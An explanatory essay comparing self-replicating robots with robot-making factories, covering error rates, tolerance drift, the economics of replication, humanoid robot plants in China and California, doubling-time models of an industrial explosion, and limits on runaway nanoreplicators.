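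The factory would be faster even if it started with one constructor and had to build the rest of the billion. Suppose a constructor takes the full half hour to build another. The factory would have a billion constructors after 15 hours and a billion phages half an hour later, while the replicators would take 30 hours. The factory saves time because it builds the phages' working parts only at the end, whereas the replicators build a full set in every generation. It does need a structure with room for a billion constructors, and enough materials for them.

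Alex Goldman, commenting on the article, thought waste was a stronger objection than time. A billion replicators contain a billion copies of the factory, most of them unnecessary once there are enough phages. He suggested that early generations could contain factories and later ones could be just efficient workers.

The argument depends on the factory being close to where its products are used. Templeton assumed that phages would lose only a little time in travel, because there would be factories all around the body and the environment. A robot sent from a factory on Earth to Mars loses months. Templeton rejected products that copy themselves in the field, but he didn't reject all replication. His constructors copy themselves with the factory's help, and "super-factories" under human control would make more factories.

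### Faults and drift

A factory can also check its work more cheaply, which matters because even a low error rate can leave most robots with a fault when assembly takes many steps. If each of 1,000 steps goes right 99.9 per cent of the time, only about 37 per cent of robots have no faults. If inspectors then find and repair 99 of every 100 faults, the share rises to about 99 per cent.

Those numbers are invented, but a real humanoid may need even more steps. Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*, a report on the Chinese robot maker UBTECH, gives a figure of more than 2,000 screws per humanoid. If one screw in a thousand were fitted badly, about 14 per cent of robots would have every screw right before inspection, and 98 per cent would after the same inspection and repair.

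A replicator could also inspect its copies, but it would use the test equipment much less. According to Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*, UBTECH tests each complete robot for more than four hours. If a robot comes off the line every ten minutes, as the company plans, at least 24 robots must be being tested at any moment. A couple of dozen test stations can therefore serve a plant that makes 10,000 robots a year. If 10,000 robots built one another in 10,000 places, each would need its own test station or a way to reach a shared one.

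Factory records also make faults easier to trace. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), UBTECH gives each robot a serial number linked to records of its parts, batches, assembly settings and test results. If a batch of bearings turns out to be bad, the company can find the other robots that contain them. Replicators in scattered places could keep similar records, but someone would have to collect them to spot a pattern.

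Replicators could multiply even if most of their copies were faulty. If 37 per cent of copies work and each working machine attempts three, it leaves 1.1 working copies on average, so the population slowly grows. But the owner pays for nearly three sets of parts for every robot that works.

Copies can inherit errors from a replicator's tools even when the description is perfect. A replicator works with its own arm and measuring instruments, and if those are slightly inaccurate, the copy's may be slightly worse, as with the simulated arms of Kabamba and colleagues.

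Suppose tolerances, the margins of error in the size of each part, get 1 per cent wider every generation. After 70 generations they will have doubled, because 1.01⁷⁰ is about 2. If a hole in the first robot could be a hundredth of a millimetre too wide, the same hole 70 generations later could be two hundredths too wide, which may be enough to make a bearing rattle.

The damage depends on the number of generations, and a large population may have had only a few. If the number of robots doubles in each generation, one robot becomes more than 16,000 after 14 generations, when the tolerances are only 15 per cent wider. Nobody would ever reach 70 doublings, which would give more than a billion trillion robots. The risk is greater for a slow line, such as a machine on a remote base that builds one replacement for itself each year and then wears out. That line reaches its seventieth generation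 in 70 years, with only one working robot at the end. If tolerances widened faster, by 5 per cent a generation, they would double after about 14 generations.

To prevent drift, each new robot has to check its tools against a standard that did not come from its parent. If every robot uses the same steel gauge, the seventieth can be as accurate as the first. Factory technicians routinely recalibrate their machines against such a standard, so the ten-thousandth robot is no further from it than the first. A replicator on another planet could use a laser as its standard, since light from the right kind of laser has the same wavelength everywhere, but the replicator would need to make lasers or import them.

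### When replicators could be cheaper

The opening post in *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots* argues that a replicator could compete with factories in an ordinary market. Its author, who had trained as a mechanical engineer, proposed a robot arm about as complex as a RepRap that would assemble a copy of itself, without human help, from parts delivered by mail. The author estimated that robot arms, from $200 hobby models to precise ones at over $40,000, sell for about twice the cost of their components. The rest of the price covers engineering, assembly and shipping, and an arm that built its own copies would avoid much of that cost.

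If components make up half the price, as that estimate suggests, a robot that assembles itself for free can at best cost half as much. The real saving would be smaller, because somebody still has to design the robot and ship the parts, and a customer who orders six motors pays more for each than a factory that orders 60,000. The parts would also still come from factories. Another participant asked why the robot shouldn't just order a finished robot online, since that would be self-replication too. The author replied that the aim was a lower price, so the proposal depends on how much assembly adds to the cost.

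Another objection is that an owner who kept improving a working replicator would end up with something very like the industry we already have. The owner might design separate robots for mining, refining and generating power, make most of them larger, and put each near its ore or energy supply. Other robots would then have to carry things between them. This specialisation would make each step more efficient, but no single machine could then copy itself.

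One contributor agreed that factories would be cheaper in conventional situations, but thought there were exceptions. The clearest is when the robots are needed far away. If a robot weighs *M* kilograms, freight costs *r* per kilogram, and a replicator at the destination can make a fraction *c* of the robot's mass locally (its closure by mass), then making the robot there saves *r* × *c* × *M* in freight. For a 60-kilogram robot and 95 per cent closure, that is $570 at $10 per kilogram, which a small increase in manufacturing cost would cancel out. At an illustrative $100,000 per kilogram, it is $5.7 million, and even a very inefficient replicator might be worth having. But the seed has to be shipped too, and a 100-tonne seed, the size NASA's team planned, would save freight overall only after making about 1,750 of these robots.

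Sudden changes in demand could also favour replicators if a factory is expensive to expand or shrink. A surge in demand would have to last several generations of copying, because a factory with spare capacity can respond at once. Factories may also expand faster than this argument assumes. NDTV's *One Robot Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reproduces a post in which UBTECH claimed to have gone "from 1,000 to 10,000 units" in less than nine months. The company must have meant capacity, since its new plant had just opened. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, so replicators would need a doubling time of less than 12 weeks to keep up. They might benefit more when demand falls, because general-purpose robots can stop copying and do other work, while an empty factory still costs money.

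The contributor also mentioned equipment that is constantly damaged, for example by cosmic rays. If 200 out of 1,000 replicators fail in a year, the other 800 can restore the population by making one copy for every four machines. A single factory in the same place might stop after one serious failure. But self-replication helps only where the factory or its supply route is also in danger. If robots keep breaking in a mine, the cheapest solution may be a factory outside the mine.

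Finally, the opening post argued that much of the cost of an automated factory is the human work of setting it up, and that self-replication would remove this cost. Another participant replied that companies use people to set up factories because people are cheaper than robots, and that this will change as robots multiply. Even then, a company could use robots to build factories whose products don't replicate. In the invented case above, robots that halved the cost of building the factory would lower the break-even point from 12,000 robots to about 5,300, so replicators would be the better choice for fewer orders.

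Replicators also become less efficient when engineers simplify them to make copying easier. In the discussion of *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a participant suggests that a human economy without pianos, piano makers or piano teachers would probably be a little more productive. A self-reproducing factory would need many more such simplifications, and some would make it less efficient. For example, a designer might use one available metal for parts that would work better in several. According to another comment, these losses might be worth accepting to make the first system smaller and cheaper, but it should be much larger than a cubic metre anyway. A larger system has room for more specialised machines, so it keeps more of what makes a factory cheap.

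Some people might choose replicators even at a higher price. The person whose post opened the wealth debate liked them partly because a small team could develop one with little money, and every buyer would own a bit of the means of production. If a few enthusiasts feel this way, replicators could exist even if they were never the cheapest way to make robots.

### Factories where robots make robots

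Companies already use robots to make robots, but in the way that Freitas and Merkle recommend, with the production equipment in a plant and products that cannot replicate. This basic arrangement is familiar in industry. The best-known example is FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, which has used its own robot arms to make others near Mount Fuji for more than two decades. An arm that FANUC sends to a car plant cannot make another arm there. According to company figures reported in the press in the early 2000s, FANUC made about 50 robots a day and could run production for up to 30 days without supervision.

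Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) reports that UBTECH's plant went into operation on 12 September 2026, with the capacity to make 10,000 humanoids a year and a robot coming off the line every ten minutes. The two figures are consistent, since at that rate 10,000 robots would take about 208 eight-hour days. But both describe what the plant should be able to do, and MixNews, a Latvian news site, points out that UBTECH still has to prove the capacity in sustained operation. MixNews also notes that ten minutes is the time between finished robots rather than the time it takes to build one, as the tests alone take more than four hours.

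UBTECH describes the plant as "robots building robots". Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, traces the details to the company's own account on the social network WeChat, where UBTECH says its Cruzr humanoids unload, stack and carry materials. Final assembly depends on other equipment, including lifting aids, rotating tables and robot arms that work beside people. Kiến Thức reports that the arms help workers tighten screws. MixNews notes that UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do alone.

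The humanoids mostly carry things, according to UBTECH's own description. This is useful work that a humanoid can do in a building designed for people. But MixNews observes that for a single operation, a company can choose a specialised machine that doesn't have to walk or balance. The layout at Liuzhou is consistent with this.

UBTECH may find it harder to get enough orders than to build robots quickly. Gasgoo reports that the company sold 921 full-size robots in the first half of 2026, about 20 times as many as a year earlier. At that rate it would use less than a fifth of the new plant's capacity. Its total of 16,123 humanoids for the same period includes smaller models. Revenue from the full-size robots was 590 million yuan, or roughly 640,000 yuan each. Until sales catch up with capacity, the plant's fixed costs are spread over fewer robots, which raises the cost of each one.

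The plant also relies heavily on other factories. In the Global Times report, UBTECH vice president Pang Jianxin said that mass-producing complex components without China's supply chain would be extremely difficult unless a manufacturer gave up any cost advantage. He was explaining an advantage over foreign competitors, but a replicator would face even more difficulty, because with full closure it must make parts, such as gearboxes, that a company outside China can import.

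XPeng, a Chinese electric car maker, launched a humanoid robot production line in Guangzhou on 8 September 2026. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports that the company's IRON robot completed automated final assembly and walked off the line. XPeng said that machines do more than 80 per cent of the core manufacturing processes, but that figure depends on which processes the company counts as core. techAU's *XPENG’s IRON humanoid walks off a new production line* points out that finishing one robot doesn't show that a line can make a thousand, and lists volume and yield among the things XPeng had yet to prove.

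By late November, XPeng was planning to start mass production in January 2027 instead of by the end of 2026. Faisal (2026), in *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor*, reports that XPeng plans to make one robot every two and a half minutes at full capacity. With the same working hours as in the Liuzhou calculation, that would be 40,000 robots a year. The first robots will mostly receive customers, guide visitors and carry out inspections at XPeng's own stores and industrial parks. Greeting customers doesn't increase production, so XPeng's line is a highly automated robot factory rather than an example of robots reproducing.

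1X (2026) announced in April that its factory in Hayward, California, had begun full-scale production of a home robot called NEO. The company claimed a capacity of 10,000 robots a year and employed more than 200 people there. It makes many of the robot's parts, including motors, batteries and sensors, but buys the main computer from Nvidia. This gives the factory higher closure than one that only assembles parts, but it requires specialised equipment, such as automated lines that wind copper coils.

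Reports disagree about whether NEOs help to build other NEOs. TechRadar's *Ces robots humanoïdes commencent déjà à se fabriquer entre eux* claims that in essence they do, based on a promotional video in which NEOs carry, sort and collect parts while a large human workforce assembles the robots. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (2026) reports that the factory does not currently use NEOs to build more NEOs, and that the founder, Bernt Børnich, calls this the long-term goal. The Los Angeles Times article is better evidence because it draws on an interview with the company rather than a few scenes in an advertisement. Even if the video shows real work, sorting gears is a small part of making a robot.

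Børnich also told the Los Angeles Times that 1X needs a lot of skilled workers to increase production. If 200 people each work 2,000 hours a year and the factory reaches full capacity, each robot takes about 40 hours of human work, or more if the factory makes fewer robots. Saving that labour could be worthwhile on a robot that costs $20,000. If NEOs eventually did those jobs, the factory as a whole would be closer to a replicator, but a NEO in a customer's home would still be unable to make another one.

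## How fast could machines that make machines multiply?

If robots did all the work in a robot factory and in the mines, steelworks, chip plants and power stations that supply it, the system as a whole would replicate, although no machine in it could copy itself. Similarly, a honeybee hive can split into two hives, although its workers rarely have offspring.

Machines could multiply even if factories remain the best way to make robots. Efficient, specialised factories would speed this up, because a system that makes its parts with less work can double sooner.

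### Doubling times

If a population starts with *N*₀ machines and doubles every *T* years, then after *t* years it contains

*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

Ten doublings multiply the population by about 1,000, twenty by about a million, and thirty by about a billion. Starting with 1,000 robots instead of one therefore saves only about ten doublings.

To estimate *T*, let *h* be the hours of robot labour needed to make one more robot, including all the work upstream in mines, refineries and parts factories. Let *H* be the hours that each robot works in a year. A population of *N* robots then supplies *N* × *H* hours a year, which is enough to make *N* × *H*/*h* new robots. If the new robots start work at once, the population grows at a continuous rate of *H*/*h* per year, and

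*T* = ln 2 × *h*/*H*

where ln 2 is about 0.693. For example, if a robot takes 4,000 hours to make and works 6,000 hours a year, *T* is about 0.46 years, or five and a half months. One robot would become a million in a little over nine years.

The value of *h* is hard to know. The estimate above of 40 hours of human work per robot covers only the work inside 1X's factory. The true figure also includes the work of building the extra factories and power stations that a growing robot population needs. If *h* were 40,000 hours, the doubling time would be 4.6 years.

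Robots also wear out. A robot that works 6,000 hours a year for five years works 30,000 hours in its life, so if a new robot takes more than 30,000 hours to make, the population shrinks. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, express this condition as the ratio of the rate at which each robot adds new ones to the rate at which robots retire. The population multiplies by its own work only if the ratio is above one. In the 4,000-hour example, the ratio is 7.5, and wear lengthens the doubling time only slightly, to about 0.53 years.

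The ratio does not have to be large to matter over a long period. In the main scenario of Zaccone and colleagues, people and ordinary factories produce a billion humanoids by 2050 and nearly 4 billion by 2100, when there are about 10 billion humans. For robots to match the human population by 2100, each would have to add about two more in its working life, although this number varies a lot with the assumptions. The billion comes from a market projection by the bank Morgan Stanley, and the model has no separate limits for chips or materials, so the scenario is not evidence that any of this will happen.

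Rapid growth in sales does not show that robots are replicating. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. But output started from almost nothing, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of robot arms has recently doubled only about every eight years, even though companies such as FANUC have used arms to make arms for decades. The existing arms could help make many more, but customers aren't ordering that many.

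### When one part runs short

Like the lunar factory with its fixed shipments, a robot population cannot keep growing exponentially if it depends on a vitamin part that arrives at a fixed rate. Suppose that 1,000 robots with the doubling time of 0.46 years need a chip they cannot make, and that outside suppliers deliver enough chips for 500,000 robots a year. There are enough chips for almost four years, but after that the population can grow by only 500,000 a year.

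| Years | Robots with unlimited chips | Robots with chips for 500,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 403,000 | 397,000 |
| 6 | 8.1 million | 1.4 million |
| 8 | 163 million | 2.4 million |
| 10 | 3.3 billion | 3.4 million |

These figures are invented, and they hold only if nobody stores spare chips in the early years and no robot wears out. If robots lasted five years, the population would level off at 2.5 million, because from that point each new robot would only replace one that had worn out.

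The limit of 500,000 is realistic for a different part, the precision reducer, which is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of robot components with the number in a typical humanoid and found that precision reducers would run out first. A typical humanoid uses six of one type, planetary reducers, and factories make about 3 million of those a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids. That is about 30 times the number made in 2025.

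But the supply of reducers can grow. Their parts have to be accurate to micrometres, rather than the nanometres of chip-making, and a reducer factory doesn't need a clean room. Denain and Rivière think output could rise by 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand surged. When the supply of a scarce part grows, the robot population eventually grows at the same rate. For instance, if chip output rose by 20 per cent a year, the robot population would eventually double every 3.8 years, even if robots could assemble copies in an afternoon.

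### Solar cells in the desert

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a system that would need no deliveries. Discover's *Robot, Build Thyself* explains that they wanted to remove carbon dioxide from the air by turning it into rock. Nobody could afford to buy as much machinery as this would take, so they concluded that the machinery would have to build itself.

Freitas and Merkle describe the system as a large solar array and a colony of specialised machines, called auxons, that use sunlight, dirt and air to make more solar cells and more auxons. The design follows the factory argument, since each auxon does one job and only the colony replicates. An auxon would weigh about 20 kilograms, and the colony would take roughly 139 days to replicate. At that pace, a one-hectare array could grow to cover a million square kilometres in about ten years.

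Energy gives a rough check on the 139-day doubling time. The labour formula also works for energy if *h* is the energy needed to make a solar panel and *H* is the energy the panel produces in a year. If a panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, which is fairly typical today, the array cannot double in less than about 250 days. Doubling would take longer in practice, because the same panels have to power the digging, the refining and the production of auxons. To double in 139 days, the panels would have to generate, in about 200 days, all the energy used to make themselves and the machines. This is ambitious but not absurd, so the main doubt about the scheme is whether a few kinds of small machine could make everything from dirt.

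Crowding could slow the colony well before it filled the desert. Freitas and Merkle point out that machines in the middle of a colony soon have no free ground beside them, so only those at the edge can add copies. The population then grows with the square of the number of generations. For example, a colony of hexagonal machines that adds one ring per generation has 1,261 machines after 20 generations, compared with about a million if every machine had kept copying. Machines that can travel avoid this for a while, and human industry avoids it with roads and ships, but the colony must then use energy and labour for transport.

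Freitas and Merkle also plotted the mass of many replicators against their replication time. Heavier replicators tend to be slower. The time rises as the fourth root of the mass, so a machine 10,000 times heavier takes about ten times as long. The large machines on the chart are only designs, and their replication times vary widely. NASA's 100-tonne lunar factory was meant to copy itself in a year, while a 443-tonne space probe would have needed almost 54 years.

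### The industrial explosion

More recent estimates concern how fast existing industry could grow if it no longer needed human workers. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describe three stages. At first AI systems direct human workers, then robots take over the physical work, and eventually nanotechnology replaces ordinary machines. They estimate that robots and their factories could double about once a year in the second stage, using today's physical technology, and that replicators in the third stage might copy themselves in days or weeks.

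*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) derives a doubling time of months from how quickly a robot could earn enough to buy another. The paper assumes that a robot replacing a worker who earns $50,000 a year could bring its owner at least $250,000 a year. At an illustrative price of $50,000, the robot would pay for another in ten weeks. But the buyer would still have to wait for somebody to build it, as the paper acknowledges. Each robot's income would also fall as robots became common and competed for work.

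In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers the economic effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He calculates that a $30,000 robot doing the work of somebody paid $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. Yet he expects a fully automated economy to take about a year to double, because a robot can't make steel without a steelworks. Most of the work in such an economy would go into buildings, machinery and metal, and robots would be a small part of its output.

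Binder gives the details in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used US government tables showing what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. He then applied a method, also von Neumann's, for finding the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together if they reinvest everything they make.

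With free labour and plants running as they do today, the economy would double in 1.1 years. Paying for robots and computers raises this to 1.2 years, and costlier mining and energy raise it to about 1.4. Delays in delivering equipment and constructing buildings raise it to about 1.5. If people also consume much of the output, as one standard economic model suggests they would, the doubling time rises to about three years.

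These figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery is about 1 per cent of United States output and would have to be about 17 per cent to reach that mix. In the second post, Binder finds that energy production would take around four years to double for the first time and roughly half as long to double again.

In the third, he estimates that the doubling time could fall to between four and eight months if companies changed their methods. For instance, they could stop building offices and return to some older production methods that used more labour and less machinery. A commenter on that post estimated five weeks by assuming that everything was made at a fifth of its normal size, reasoning that a tool that travels a fifth of the distance finishes sooner. He acknowledged that this doesn't work for ovens or electric motors, and each product would contain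 only 1/125 as much material.

| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lackner and Wendt, 1995 | Solar array and auxons | About 139 days | A colony makes everything from dirt, air and sunlight |
| Davidson and Hadshar, 2025 | Robots and their factories | About 1 year | AI and robots do all the work |
| Binder, 2026, present methods | All industrial output | 1.1 to 3 years | Full automation, the right mix of industries |
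| Binder, 2026, changed methods | All industrial output | 4 to 8 months | As above, with cheaper equipment and older methods |
| Denain and Rivière, 2026 | Yearly output of humanoids | 6 months, from 2022 to 2025 | None: people ran the factories |

### Objections to the fast estimates

Mines and factories take years to build, which slows growth but doesn't set a minimum doubling time. If a mine takes three years to open and the number of robots doubles every year, the robots can start eight times as many mines at the end of those three years as at the beginning.

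Binder's third post includes a simple model of this. If equipment could reproduce at a rate *a* with no delay, and each new piece takes *L* years to come into use, then the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *a* × *e*^(−*gL*)

With *a* at 0.8 per year, the economy would double in about ten months without delays and in about 22 months with a two-year delay. If the equipment worked ten times faster, the economy would double in about a month without delays and in eight months with the same two-year delay. Construction time therefore matters much more for the most extreme forecasts than for forecasts of doubling in one or two years.

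Chips are a more serious problem for Binder's method. In the comments on his first post, a reader argued that semiconductor production might be too complex to double every year, even with massive spending. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment needed, so the economy could invest more in them to make up for long lead times. He conceded that his tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Measuring by cost can hide a scarce part, just as measuring closure by mass does, and a table in dollars doesn't show how many companies know how to make that part.

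Human labour can be a vitamin part too. Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. At one doubling a year, that takes a little over four years. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then, but this is a guess, since those are the tasks that had proved hardest to automate.

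All of this depends on robots being able to do physical work as well as people can. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is named partly for the observation that machines often struggle with movements that people find easy. In its worked example, computers take over mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Those numbers illustrate how the model behaves and are not a forecast, but under them Binder's timeline would not start until year 92. He thinks the gap between mental and physical automation will be short, because an AI that could do every remote job would already have the skills to control a robot.

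The fairest criticism of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, is that its analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. A person who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum made this point. After reviewing nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, Erdil and Besiroglu similarly thought in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace most human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

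Binder's tables record real purchases of steel, cement and electricity, so they are good evidence that materials and equipment alone would not limit growth to a few per cent a year. They contain no evidence that robots can replace the workers. The replicator they describe would also be as large as a national economy, and millions of people could see it growing.

### Microscopic replicators

A free-range replicator too small to see would pose a very different danger. No such machine exists, and nobody knows how to build one. But living things show that fast copying is physically possible. Duckweed can double its mass in less than 48 hours, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* can double in less than ten minutes, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

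In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a replicator copying itself every 1,000 seconds in a bottle of chemicals. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one replicator would have become 68 billion. He calculated that with unlimited chemicals they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but the chemicals in the bottle would run out long before then. Duckweed also multiplies quickly, but it has never covered the Earth because it fills its pond, uses up the nutrients and gets eaten.

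In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Robert Freitas worked out what would limit replicators in the natural environment. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment, and his replicators would consume living things for energy and materials. He found that they would be limited by how fast they could spread to new food, by the chemical elements they needed, and by the heat they gave off.

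The elements a replicator needs matter because living things are mostly carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. A replicator made of those four would find material in any forest. One that also needed titanium would find very little of it there, and that shortage would limit its numbers.

Heat is the hardest limit to avoid. Freitas assumed that replicators would use about 100 megajoules to make each kilogram of new replicators, roughly the energy in three litres of petrol, and nearly all of this would end up as heat. If making a kilogram takes energy *E*, a growing population gives off

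ln 2 × *E*/*T*

for every kilogram it already contains. With a doubling time of 1,000 seconds, each kilogram would release about 69 kilowatts, as much as more than 20 electric kettles. A colony that copied itself so quickly would be hard to miss and might cook itself.

Slower replicators would run cooler and be harder to notice, but people would have more time to respond. Freitas calculated that replicators consuming the living world slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take around 20 months. He thought even this much warming would be detectable at once. A rough calculation supports this, since converting a trillion tonnes of living matter in that time would release heat at about 100 times the rate at which humanity uses energy.

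He recommended banning some replicator experiments and using satellites to continuously scan the Earth's surface for unexplained heat. He concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough for people to respond. The conclusion about heat rests on basic physics, but the 100-megajoule figure is an assumption about machines that nobody has designed.

His conclusion about the response is weaker, because it depends on somebody having a way to stop the replicators. If people noticed them after they had consumed a thousandth of their food supply, the replicators would need only ten more doublings to consume the rest. That would take ten months if they doubled every month, but less than three hours if they doubled every 1,000 seconds.

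The heat limit would barely constrain large robots. Even if building them took 100 megajoules per kilogram, a population that doubled once a year would release only about two watts per kilogram from construction, not much more than a resting human body does. Their growth depends more on the supply of chips and other precision parts, on power stations, and on how quickly somebody can build the next factory. A microscopic free-range replicator would by definition need no factory or deliveries, so its designer would have to solve all of those problems inside a machine smaller than a grain of dust.

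## Could a designer give a robot the ability to replicate without meaning to?

Nobody is likely to build a microscopic free-range replicator by accident, because it would need too many difficult abilities at once. A robot that assembles copies of itself from complicated ready-made parts needs far less, so a designer could more easily build one by accident. Something similar has already happened in a laboratory with clusters of frog cells.

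### Five abilities in one small machine

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the risks of molecular manufacturing, set out a detailed case against such an accident. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, it lists five abilities that a runaway nanomachine would have to combine in one small package:

- *Mobility*: it can travel through the environment.
- *Shell*: it has a thin barrier that keeps out ultraviolet light and stray chemicals.
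- *Control*: it carries a complete set of plans, and computers that can interpret them.
- *Metabolism*: it can break down whatever chemicals it finds into simple raw materials, or feedstock.
- *Fabrication*: it can turn the feedstock into more machines.

A machine would need all five abilities. Sunlight or stray chemicals could destroy it if it had no shell, and somebody would have to feed it if it had no metabolism. Fitting all five abilities into one machine would also be difficult, because the plans and computers alone would take up significant space even at this scale. The Center concluded that molecular manufacturing poses "absolutely no risk" of producing gray goo by accident.

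The Center also saw little reason for anyone to combine the five abilities on purpose. Gray goo would have essentially no commercial or military value, though a blackmailer might find a use for it. The Center also worried about hobbyists, because some people write computer viruses for the challenge and others release them, but both a hobbyist and a blackmailer would know what they were building.

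### What changed after 1986

Drexler was much more worried about accidents when he wrote *Engines of Creation*. He imagined artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers," he warned. By 2004, he and Phoenix had argued in the paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. Phoenix said that runaway replication would come from "a deliberate and difficult engineering process, not an accident".

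According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press report on the paper, Drexler's original assembler design would have used robots the size of bacteria to join molecules together. Someone could direct such a system to build a copy of itself. If the system was also small and self-contained, it would need only a way to move and the equipment to feed on living matter to be able to spread.

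Drexler later proposed doing the work in a factory. Freitas and Merkle describe his 1992 outline, in which small organic molecules pass through ten stages of machinery. Each stage uses larger machines than the last to combine larger pieces, and a product weighing about a kilogram comes out after roughly an hour.

The 2004 paper likewise replaces free-floating robots with simple arms inside a factory. An arm removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket. The factory would be no more mobile than a desktop printer and would need purified chemicals. The machines engineers built while developing the factory would also be tools that could not work by themselves. If that is right, engineers would not come close to building a runaway replicator at any stage of development.

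This is a good reason to think that a fixed factory won't turn into gray goo, but it doesn't justify claiming "absolutely no risk", because somebody could still choose a different design. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, were more careful, claiming only that a *controlled* nanofactory would pose no inherent danger. Phoenix was also the Center's director of research, so the Center's list and the 2004 paper are not independent opinions. GiveWell, which advises charitable donors, agrees in its review *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* that gray goo would require deliberate design. It is also highly uncertain whether anyone could make such machines.

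The argument covers only how a runaway replicator might come to exist. Drexler's 1986 warning could also apply to a replicator that someone builds on purpose and then lets escape, as laboratories have sometimes done with viruses. Moving production into factories makes such an escape less likely only if researchers also stop building replicators.

### Multiplying the odds

The five-abilities argument is tempting to put into numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that a designer has a 1 in 100 chance of producing each ability by accident. If the five accidents are independent, the chance of getting all of them in one design is

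(1/100)⁵ = 1 in 10 billion

If engineers produced 1,000 new designs a year, they would make this mistake about once in 10 million years.

But accidents are independent only if one does not make another more likely, and robot designers combine several of these abilities on purpose. A general-purpose robot has to move around, follow instructions and handle objects to sell. If designers already include mobility, control and fabrication, only two abilities have to arise by accident, and the chance rises to 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 designs a year, that would be an average of one accidental self-replicating design every ten years.

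The second estimate is too pessimistic, because handling objects does not count as fabrication under the Center's definition. The table compares the five abilities with those of a typical humanoid robot.

| Ability | What a humanoid has | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Legs, balance and navigation | Little, on ground that it can walk on |
| Shell | A casing that keeps out dust | Protection against years of weather |
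| Control | A computer that can follow instructions | Complete plans for all its own parts |
| Metabolism | A battery that charges from a socket | Its own power supply, and any way to refine materials |
| Fabrication | Hands that can use tools and fit parts together | The machines that make motors, bearings and chips |

The gap in control could be the easiest to close, since the plans are only data. Closing the gaps in metabolism and fabrication would mean replacing mines, refineries and chip plants, which no laboratory robot has come close to doing. An estimate of 1 in 100 for the chance of doing that by accident is far too high. If the chance of accidental metabolism were one in a billion, the total could not exceed one in a billion, even if every robot already had the other four abilities. The case against an accident therefore depends on the difficulty of the hardest ability, and the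 number of abilities required adds little to it.

Designers also have good reasons to add the missing abilities one at a time. Suppose a company has 50 robots at a mine on the Moon. Breakdowns are expensive, so it first asks for robots that can replace any part in one another. Freight is expensive too, so it then asks for a workshop that can make every spare part from local rock. Once both systems work, the robots can make a full set of parts and assemble them into a fifty-first robot. Full self-repair with locally made parts is very nearly self-replication, even if the company wanted only repairs.

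In this kind of accident, the designers would overlook what the robots' abilities could do in combination. But to make every spare part on the Moon, a company would have to build an expensive chip plant there, and its engineers would probably notice that they could use it to make more robots. A company that only wanted repairs would be more likely to import the chips, which would leave the robots dependent on deliveries.

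Freitas and Merkle call accidents the least problematic danger of a new technology, because companies try to sell reliable products and avoid lawsuits. These incentives work well against faults such as a jammed arm, but may work less well here because the lunar robots would have no fault. They would pass every test of whether they could repair one another.

### Two factories that make the same things

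A robot that works among people may not need metabolism or much fabrication, because it can use parts made by others. A comparison on the Foresight Institute's site helps explain how much this matters. It describes two desktop factories, one fed refined chemicals and the other fed cassettes of ready-made blocks.

The block-making machinery in the chemical-fed factory can make only blocks. To copy itself, the factory would also have to build that machinery, which the contributor guesses would take about 100 times as much mechanism. The block-fed factory can copy itself as long as its designer builds it out of blocks.

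Both factories make the same range of products, including block-fed factories, but neither can make a chemical-fed one. A customer would have to buy containers of supplies for either machine, at about the same price. The customer might reasonably think the block-fed machine was more capable because it can copy itself, although it does far less of the work.

The choice of input can therefore determine whether a machine is a replicator, and the person who makes that choice may be thinking about something else. Suppose an engineer designs the block-fed factory to make cups and chairs, and builds its frame from blocks because they are cheap. Without any unlikely series of accidents, the factory now needs only a file with its own plans to make another factory.

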